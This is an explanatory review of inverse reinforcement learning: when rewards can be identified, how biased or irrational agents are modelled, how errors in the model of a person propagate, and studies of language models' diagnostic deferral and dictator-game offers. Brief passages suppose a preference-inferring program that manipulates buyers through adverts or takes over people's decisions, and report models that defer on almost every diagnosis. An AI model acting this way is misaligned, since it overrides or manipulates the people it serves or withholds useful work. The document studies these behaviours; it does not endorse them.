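Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the result of Cao and colleagues into a test that an observer can run on a computer. Each agent's policy leaves one unknown number for each state, its state value V. Because the agents share a reward, every action in every state gives an equation linking their values:

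σ ln π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = σ ln π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′).

With n states, there are 2n unknown values. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The number is one less than 2n because no choices can reveal a constant added to all the rewards. Whether the equations are independent depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher can check a planned experiment before observing any choices. When the transition probabilities are estimated, a tiny error can make dependent equations look independent, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case.

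More agents sometimes help, and so does assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. But without such a restriction, no number of agents is enough if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what the agents do. The weather is an example for ice-cream sellers. Adding 10 to the reward of every action on sunny days doesn't change what a seller does in any town, because no seller can make the sun shine.

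### Letting the observer choose

The observer can learn faster by designing the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can set any transition probabilities and watch an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. In each round, it pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The states the agent prefers go through to the next round, until one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

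The observer then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state. The agent can stay there forever, or accept a gamble that sends it to the worst state forever with probability α and to the best state forever otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when α is 40 per cent, the state's reward lies 60 per cent of the way from the worst to the best. The observer finds the indifference point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of α, for all the states at once. For 1,000 states, about 20 experiments would find the best and worst, and seven more would place every other reward to within 1 per cent of the full range. The zero point and scale remain arbitrary, and a reward of zero in every state still fits any behaviour.

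Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x might also value a square y along the way. The observer might move the walls and find that the agent goes to y instead when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y would then be at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of the reward at x.

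Their algorithm picks the next maze that is sure to eliminate the most of the remaining possible rewards. They tested it on simulated grids of 100 squares, with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and zero in the rest. They first tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 in its worst square. They report that choosing further mazes with the algorithm effectively identified the rewards.

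### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can make some predictions about a changed environment without running more experiments. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which every reward that fits two agents leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains unknown. In the ice-cream example, the unknown value of sunshine doesn't affect predictions about any seller who can't influence the weather.

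van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can also predict what happens when some options disappear. To see how, add an option to leave with no reward to both states of the two-step example. In the second state, the agent now takes the payoff of 2 on 88.1 per cent of visits and leaves on 11.9 per cent. In the first state, it chooses B 64.6 per cent of the time, A 25.9 per cent and leaving 9.5 per cent.

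Suppose we remove the payoff in the second state, so that the agent can only leave when it gets there. B is then worth no more than leaving at once, and the true rewards predict shares of 21 per cent for B, 58 per cent for A and 21 per cent for leaving. The log policy predicts exactly the same shares, even though it is a poor description of what the agent wants. Its reward for B is ln 0.646 = −0.44, and its reward for leaving the second state is ln 0.119 = −2.13, so B's value falls to −0.44 − 0.9 × 2.13 = −2.35. This equals its reward for leaving at once, ln 0.095.

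As with comparisons between policies, this works only if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. If B reaches the second state half the time and the payoff is still there, B's true share is 41 per cent, but the log policy still predicts 64.6 per cent.

### A known exit

The observer can also identify the rewards from the option to leave, if they know what leaving is worth. Leaving then serves as the normalising action, whose reward fixes all the others. In the second state, the log odds of taking the payoff instead of leaving are ln(88.1/11.9) = 2, so the payoff is 2. The value of the second state is −ln 0.119 = 2.13. In the first state, the log odds of B against leaving are 1.91, and subtracting the discounted value of the second state, 0.9 × 2.13, leaves a reward of 0 for B. The observer has recovered every reward from one environment and can correctly predict that B's share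 will fall to 41 per cent.

Lee and colleagues use an exit in this way in their study of serial-fiction readers, and set its reward to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues also consider zero a reasonable value for an outside option in some settings, but suggest how data could replace this assumption. If a separate sample records the actual rewards for actions chosen under a known policy, the average of those rewards in each state can fix the level of the inferred rewards there.

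An observer who assumes the wrong value for the exit can infer the shaped twin's rewards. For example, if leaving the second state is really worth 1 and they set it to zero, they will infer a reward of 1 in the second state and 0.9 for B.

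## A person who gives in to temptation: when the agent is not rational

Most of the methods so far treat an agent's mistakes as random. People also make mistakes that follow a pattern, and an observer who takes the pattern for a preference will infer the wrong reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with a walk to lunch. Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café. The path passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets there she goes in. Another branch of the same shop is slightly closer to where she started.

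This walk makes little sense whichever meal she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer branch. The observer's inference depends on how they think she plans.

| Assumption about Alice | Explanation of the walk | Preferred meal |
|---|---|---|
| Rational and well informed | The doughnuts are better at the branch she chose | Doughnut |
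| Rational, with false beliefs | She didn't know that the nearer branch was open | Doughnut |
| Inconsistent over time | She gave in to temptation at the door | Café |

A rational model can also treat the walk as random error. A friend ordering tomorrow's lunch for Alice would choose differently if they relied on the last row of the table rather than on either of the other two.

### Why she changes her mind at the door

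Exponential discounting, with its constant γ, can't produce this change of mind. As Alice walks towards both meals, their discounted values grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. It fits a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

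Suppose the café is worth 24 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 10, and k is 1 per minute. The café is six minutes away, the doughnut shop is four minutes along the same path, and the doughnut shop's nearer branch is three minutes away in another direction. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 24/7 ≈ 3.4, compared with 2.5 for the nearer branch and 2 for the shop on the way, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the shop door, the café is two minutes away and its discounted value is 24/3 = 8, but the doughnut is now worth the full 10.

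The observer can infer from Alice's choice that the café is worth between 1.75 and 3 times as much to her as a doughnut. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the shop. Evans and colleagues' program similarly infers that if Alice is inconsistent over time, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not too much more.

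Alice is naive, because she expects to stick to her plan. Evans and colleagues compare her with Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own weakness. Suppose an eight-minute detour avoids both doughnut shops. It is worth 24/9 ≈ 2.7 to Beth, more than the nearer branch, so she takes it. An observer who ignores temptation might think Beth enjoys long walks. If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

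The program compares all these explanations at once. It is Bayesian, like Ramachandran and Amir's method, but its uniform prior covers the agent's beliefs, impatience, noise and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated) as well as the rewards. Each restaurant also has two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterwards.

### Asking people what Alice wants

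Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with human judgements. They first told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

Other participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

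In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. Counting choices, or using a model without time inconsistency, would suggest that the walker prefers doughnuts. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the participants chose the café. This is weaker support for the program than it looks, because the participants may have been evenly split. The paper gives a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, but with 50 people the margin is about 14. The two percentages also measure different things, since if every participant had thought the café 59 per cent likely, all of them should have chosen it.

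Alice is fictional and has no true preferences, so the experiments can test only whether the program reasons as people do, not whether it is right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

### Planners and rewards

Evans and colleagues consider only a few ways of planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer if any way of planning is possible. They define a planner as a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy, so p contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

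Many pairs are compatible with Alice's policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 24 for the café, 10 for a doughnut |
| Does what the planner above would do if every reward had the opposite sign | −24 for the café, −10 for a doughnut |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
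| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

In the second row, Alice hates the café even more than she hates doughnuts, and is so bad at planning that she pursues what she hates. The observer can reinterpret a perfectly rational agent's behaviour in the same way, since maximising R and minimising −R lead to the same actions. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the observer can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy.

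Watching the agent in other environments can reduce the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping. Here it may not help, because the planner can be any function and so can account for whatever the agent does in the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about the losses this ignorance can cause. For any policy an assistant follows on Alice's behalf, there is some reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

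### Does simplicity rule out the strange pairs?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's policy.
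2. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. This produces the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that turns the policy into a strange pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always follows this policy.

A strange pair therefore needs at most a few more instructions than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward is just as easy, so the intended pair and its opposite have nearly the same complexity. Requiring simplicity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either. A simple reward, such as zero, can go with a planner that ignores rewards, and a simple planner, such as one that looks only at immediate rewards, can go with a reward for doing whatever Alice does.

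The argument assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and that the programming language can express these instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is false in some languages, such as one built to describe the intended pair with a single symbol. Two pairs with nearly the same complexity can also differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times as likely as the other. But a difference of so few bits can depend on the choice of language, so it is a poor reason to believe that Alice likes the café.

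Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the strange ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every human bias and account for why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it.

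### Assumptions from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't get these from behaviour alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. Evans and colleagues build such assumptions into their program by allowing Alice to be tempted but not to pursue what she hates.

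An observer can justify such assumptions by looking at how the agent makes decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand decides to call. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If she were a computer program, an observer who knew what the variables in her code meant could use it to find out which calculation she had made.

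Language models could also supply normative assumptions, because they have learned from text in which people explain each other's behaviour. An observer could describe Alice's walk to a language model and use its answer as a prior over planners and rewards. The answer would probably be close to what many people would say, but people can be wrong or disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

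Assumptions about how rational a person is matter even more if the observer can influence that person. A program that treats every purchase as rational will infer that people value whatever its manipulative adverts persuade them to buy. If it instead treats people as irrational, it may infer that it would serve them better by making their decisions for them.

### Learning how someone plans

An observer who knows what a person wants in some tasks can learn how the person plans and use this to infer rewards in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with positive or negative rewards in seven squares. Some agents were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. Each also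 had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule.

The program used an agent's policies in 7,000 grids with known rewards to train a neural network to plan the way the agent did. It then searched for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the agent's policies in 1,000 other grids. A second method, which used no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's policies.

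Shah and colleagues scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards.

| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Learns from known rewards | Learns, starting from optimal | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
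| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of 12 agents | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how the agent plans worked better than assuming it. But for agents without noise, an exact planner with the wrong assumption usually beat a neural network that had learned the right one, because the network plans only approximately. The exact planner lost just 2 points when it ignored temptation, but 89 when it ignored noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well here as long as the agent eventually reaches the best square, because the observer can then identify that square. The assumption would not work for Alice, who never reaches the café.

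Learning the planner and the rewards together, without starting from an optimal planner, earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward, even though this method was the best at predicting what agents would do after the walls moved. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the same method with the optimal start. The score of 2.6 per cent was the same for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, in which a planner can account for the behaviour so well that the reward has nothing left to explain.

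Known rewards avoid this problem, but someone has to supply them. The method also assumes that people plan the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. They did not test the method on real people.

### Which mistakes are harmless

A model of a person will never be exactly right, so it matters which errors spoil the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* answers this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data:

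- If the observer assumes softmax choice with the wrong noise scale, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies every reward by the same number.
- If the observer uses Ramachandran and Amir's version of softmax, the inferred reward still gives the right best actions as long as the agent takes the best action most often. The pattern of its other mistakes doesn't matter.
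- If the observer assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, no error in this assumption is safe.
- If the observer has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

Shah and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since assuming no noise was disastrous for many of the noisy agents. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a limit on the harm from a wrong noise scale. The demonstrator's shortfall, judged by the noise scale that the learner assumes, grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the limit to a quarter. Alice's behaviour is harder to deal with because, if she gives in every time she reaches the shop, her most frequent action there is not the best one for someone who prefers the café.

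The result about discount factors describes the worst case, so inference is not necessarily hopeless. Suppose that in the two-step example action A still gives a reward of 1, but B now gives a reward of −90 and the second state gives 102. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth −90 + 91.8 = 1.8, as before, so the agent still chooses it 69 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the rewards for A and the second state, but thinks the discount factor is 0.91, infers a reward of 1.8 − 92.82 = −91.02 for B. With this inferred reward and the correct discount factor, B seems to be worth only 0.78, so the observer wrongly recommends A.

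With the original rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the same mistake would change B's value by only 0.02. The danger is greatest when large costs and benefits at different times almost cancel out, as they might for someone deciding whether to pay for a degree.

### How close is close enough?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in a model of a person by how much its predicted choices differ from the person's real ones. They first prove that a tiny error can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof relies on an invented person who behaves strangely at exactly the actions the observer sees.

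They exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward weights, so it curves downwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. This rules out an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises and then more likely again as it keeps rising. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the error in the model. In their experiments with grid worlds and a Moon-landing game, which included data from human players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

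This result is consistent with the one about discount factors. In the example with the large costs, an observer who used the true rewards with a discount factor of 0.91 would predict that the agent chooses B 86 per cent of the time, when it actually does so 69 per cent of the time. The prediction is far off even though the discount factor is only slightly wrong. An observer should therefore test a model against behaviour in situations where the rewards are known, as well as checking that its parameters look reasonable.

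*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data, and for leaving it unclear when their condition on the probabilities holds. It also objects that two sets of weights can be close and still favour very different behaviour. For example, someone who chooses tea 51 per cent of the time has almost the same utilities as someone who chooses it 49 per cent of the time, but the opposite preference. Under the paper's own measure, which ignores the overall size of the rewards, small changes in behaviour can therefore lead to large errors. The paper notes that its proof relies on rewards close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice.

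Observers can also be wrong about which options the person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't properly judge the cheaper of two packages, so she buys the other one. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. Some of these errors do much less damage than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person considered may be able to choose the safer assumption.

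### The unused gym membership

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may be unable to infer what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. Going home at any point has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After joining, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

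A naive person joins and then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. They don't try to settle which of the three is most like real people.

Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1. She joins 73 per cent of the time and, having joined, exercises 27 per cent of the time. The true rewards explain this, but so do rewards of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the results. Under both sets of rewards, joining is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is worth 1 less.

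The two sets of rewards lead to different advice. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the true rewards, so a helpful friend would encourage her to go. Under the alternative rewards it is worth −1, and she just enjoys joining gyms. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where episodes have a maximum length. For any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the person's own discount for the first step (0.5 in this example). In the gym example, an observer who knew the value of the results could work out the other two rewards and settle the question.

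### Learning from mistakes

A bias can also make a person's rewards easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever the two rewards are, so its move doesn't reveal which is larger. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Hong and colleagues cite the same work as showing that an observer who knows an agent's bias can sometimes infer its reward more accurately than if the agent were optimal.

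Developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and recent research also adjusts for biases in those ratings. Some methods give people's choices less weight whenever a comparison seems likely to mislead them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this also discounts the people who avoid the bias, and instead lets the assumed rationality depend on the response. If raters tend to favour long answers, for example, someone who chooses the shorter of two has probably not been swayed by length, so that choice deserves more weight.

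*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning, whereas most earlier methods assume a fixed policy. Alice might walk past the doughnut shop next month because she has learned to resist the doughnuts, even though her preferences haven't changed.

False beliefs remain difficult because the observer often can't measure them separately from the choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about the world, like its reward, as only partially identifiable. It works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation under any of the beliefs that fit its observed choices, rather than settling on one set of beliefs. If the nearer doughnut shop put up a large sign, Alice might go there or walk towards the café as before, depending on whether she had already known the shop was open.

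## Language models making diagnoses: weights on errors

Researchers can ask a language model for its beliefs as well as its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues described a patient and asked the model how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From the two sets of answers, they inferred how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

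They tested four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The heart cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. Clinicians specified probability models for fever and colic. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

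### Why the observer needs the probability

Suppose the model gives the condition a probability of p. Its expected costs are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: cost of deferral.

If deferral isn't an option and the probability of disease is p, diagnosing is better when a missed case is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. A model that diagnoses at a probability of 30 per cent must therefore give a missed case over 2.3 times the weight of a false alarm. If the probability it acts on is actually 50 per cent, the same decision implies only that it gives a missed case more weight than a false alarm. Inferring the weights therefore requires the probability behind the decision, even if that probability is medically wrong.

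Letting the model defer doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a noiseless model rules out the condition when its reported probability is below 10 per cent, diagnoses it above 60 per cent and defers in between. At 10 per cent, deferring and ruling out are equally good, so the weight on a deferral is 0.1 times the weight on a missed case. At 60 per cent, deferring and diagnosing are equally good, so the weight on a deferral is 0.4 times the weight on a false alarm. A missed case therefore has four times the weight of a false alarm. But if the model acts on 20 per cent when it reports 10, and on 75 per cent when it reports 60, a missed case has only 1.25 times the weight. Both explanations fit every decision, so the observer can't use fit to choose between them.

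Yamin and colleagues allow for noise with softmax choice, treating expected costs as negative rewards. Suppose a false alarm costs 5, a missed case 20 and a deferral 2, in units of the noise scale. If the probability of disease is 30 per cent, the expected costs are 3.5 for diagnosing, 6 for ruling out and 2 for deferring, so the model defers 81 per cent of the time, diagnoses 18 per cent and rules out 1 per cent. They look for the three costs that make the actual decisions most likely, and report only the ratios between them because the choices don't determine the scale.

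### Agreement with inferred and stated costs

To test whether a model's decisions were consistent, Yamin and colleagues used its reported probabilities and the inferred weights on errors to work out the best decision for each patient, then counted how often the model had made that decision. They repeated the test with the weights that the model gave when asked.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Inferred costs, reference probability in the prompt |
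|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The stated weights in the table apply to the condition in general. When the models were asked again with a particular patient's details, agreement was hardly better, at 28 to 60 per cent. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models often can't describe the weights behind their own decisions and tend to exaggerate how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

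The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. The researchers also asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a system to support clinical decisions, not which costs the models themselves use. A doctor might likewise recommend one policy for a hospital and follow another in her own practice. The low agreement shows that the stated costs don't reliably predict the models' decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the models are bad at describing themselves.

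### Models that almost always defer

High agreement can also mean that a model makes the same decision for every patient. GPT-5 with minimal effort made the best decision under its inferred costs in 98.6 per cent of diabetes cases, and the best decision under its stated costs in none. This would happen if it deferred on almost every patient but deferring was never the best decision under its stated costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 5, for example, deferring can be the best decision only if it costs less than 5/6. Yamin and colleagues report that the models almost always defer in some settings, which puts the inferred cost of deferring close to zero relative to that of a false alarm.

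If a model always defers, the weights are poorly determined, because lowering the weight on deferral always improves the fit. Similarly, the absence of bighorn sheep from riverside land showed that they avoided it but not how strongly. The decisions also don't show whether the model treats missed cases as worse than false alarms. The prompt asks what the model would decide if it had to, and those forced answers could provide some of the missing information.

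A model may also defer for reasons unrelated to how it weighs the consequences. The prompt asks whether it can make a decision, without mentioning what deferring would mean for the patient. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of language models' values, found similar behaviour. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to questions about concrete scenarios, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference". The rank correlation between the models' choices in the scenarios and the values they endorsed in the abstract fell to around zero or below. The correlation rose substantially when the researchers allowed neutral answers only to the abstract questions and forced a choice in the scenarios. The apparent gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore depends partly on which answers the researchers allow.

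### Adding a probability to the prompt

When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models deferred less and their decisions became more consistent. The inferred penalty for deferring also rose relative to the penalty for a false alarm. These changes occurred even when the added probability was the model's own earlier estimate. A coherent agent that already acted on this estimate would have no reason to decide differently.

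One explanation is that the models don't fully use their estimates unless the prompt contains them. In that case, the weights on errors inferred without a probability in the prompt are partly a result of assuming that the models acted on those estimates. Another is that seeing a number makes a model more willing to commit to an answer, which would be a real change in the weights it puts on errors.

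A third possibility is that some of the change comes from the models copying the sample answer that ends each prompt to show the format. The sample answer defers in the original prompt but makes a decision in the prompts with a probability. The researchers could check this by using the same sample answer in every prompt.

When the prompt states a probability, the observer has better reason to think that the model acts on that number. The inferred weights on errors are then less vulnerable to mistakes about the model's beliefs, but they may not apply when a doctor describes a patient without giving a probability.

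Other research finds that context changes what models choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) gave models a choice of products with cues that suggested either pleasure or practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested pleasure. Describing the purchase as a special treat increased premium choices by 248 per cent relative to the corresponding practical cue, while paying by gift card instead of from a checking account increased them by only 36 per cent. People also respond to such cues, so this doesn't make the choices incoherent, but a weight inferred under one description may not hold under another. The same is true of the weights on diagnostic errors, which describe a model together with a particular prompt.

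### Asking for particular costs

Yamin and colleagues also told the models how much weight to give each type of error, then inferred the weights again from the new decisions. They measured progress toward the requested weights on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model initially weighs missed cases and false alarms equally, and the prompt asks it to weigh missed cases four times as heavily, reaching a ratio of two counts as halfway.

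The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high effort was the most likely to move between 80 and 120 per cent of the way to the target. GPT-5 with minimal effort was the most likely to fall short, and Llama the most likely to overshoot. DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, but even GPT-5 did so in 12.5 per cent of settings with high effort and 25 per cent with minimal effort.

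The researchers then asked whether the inferred weights on errors could predict how much a prompt would help. They measured the loss from a model's decisions using the requested weights and the true outcomes. The gain is the percentage fall in this loss, so a fall from 200 to 150 is a gain of 25 per cent. For each kind of prompt, they compared the actual gains with two sets of predictions.

| What the prompt supplies | What the prediction assumes | Correlation with actual gain |
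|---|---|---|
| Costs | The model adopts the requested costs | 0.56 |
| Costs | The model adopts the costs inferred from its new decisions | 0.91 |
| Probability | Only the model's beliefs change | −0.26 |
| Probability | Its beliefs change, and so do its inferred costs | 0.75 |

The first and third rows show how well an observer could predict the gain. For cost prompts, the predictions account for about 31 per cent of the variation in gains, so an observer could use them to judge roughly where such a prompt would help most. The predictions fail for probability prompts, where settings with larger predicted gains tended to have slightly smaller actual gains.

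The other two rows use costs inferred from decisions that the models made after the prompt, so they are not forecasts. The correlation of 0.91 shows that a change in costs describes the effect of the cost prompts well. The rise from −0.26 to 0.75 supports Yamin and colleagues' conclusion that supplying a probability also changes the inferred costs, but the sample answer may have caused part of that change.

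### Checking the reported probabilities

Because the inferred costs depend heavily on the reported probabilities, Yamin and colleagues checked them in several ways. When they added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5 per cent. Asking each model for its probability five times and using the average changed this ratio by less than 2 per cent.

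Neither check would detect a consistent bias. If a model always reports a probability of 30 per cent when it acts on 50 per cent, averaging its answers still gives 30 per cent, and the inferred weight on a missed case relative to a false alarm would be 2.3 times too high.

They also tested whether a patient's true condition helped to predict the model's decision once they knew its reported probability. If it does, the model must be using medical information that its report leaves out. Yamin and colleagues had earlier found that the simple question about probability performed well on tests like this. Consistently biased reports could still pass, because if the model always reports 30 per cent when it acts on 50, the report carries the same information as an accurate one.

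The models' probabilities also changed when the question mentioned how bad errors would be. The typical change was 22 percentage points for Llama, compared with 10 points between repeated answers to the original question. For GPT-5 with high effort it was 11 points, compared with 9. The chance that a patient has heart disease doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss it, so the models' answers don't fully separate beliefs from preferences. Using the altered probabilities changed the typical ratio of the weight on missed cases to the weight on false alarms by about 0.6 for Llama and by 0.1 to 0.2 for the other models.

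### Fairness or fear of rejection?

Beliefs can also distort the weights that researchers infer from economic games. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked language models to divide a pot of money with another player. In this dictator game, the other player can accept or reject the offer, but the first player keeps everything if the offer is rejected. A selfish player should therefore offer nothing, but most of the models offered close to half.

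The researchers inferred how much the models dislike unequal outcomes. If x is the share offered, the model's utility is

u(x) = (1 − x) − a × max(1 − 2x, 0) − b × max(2x − 1, 0).

The weight a is the penalty for keeping more than half, and b is the penalty for giving away more than half. Keeping everything is worth 1 − a and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the equal split is worth more if a is above 0.5. Cook and colleagues add softmax noise and estimate a, b and the noise scale from the offers.

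For most models, the estimate of *a* was between about 1.5 and 3.7, compared with about 0.42 in a review of human studies that the paper cites. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, at about 0.17. Gemma 3's weights could not be estimated because it always offered nothing. Constant deferral causes the same problem.

Cook and colleagues say the utility function explains the offers well because the noise is small and the size of the pot makes little difference. But the noise is large enough that, with the estimates for Phi 4, the formula predicts an exactly equal split only about 42 per cent of the time. The formula also can't make 40 per cent the best offer, because below half, the utility either always rises or always falls as the offer increases. It can explain such offers only as noise, although one Phi 4 response gave reasons for choosing exactly 40 per cent.

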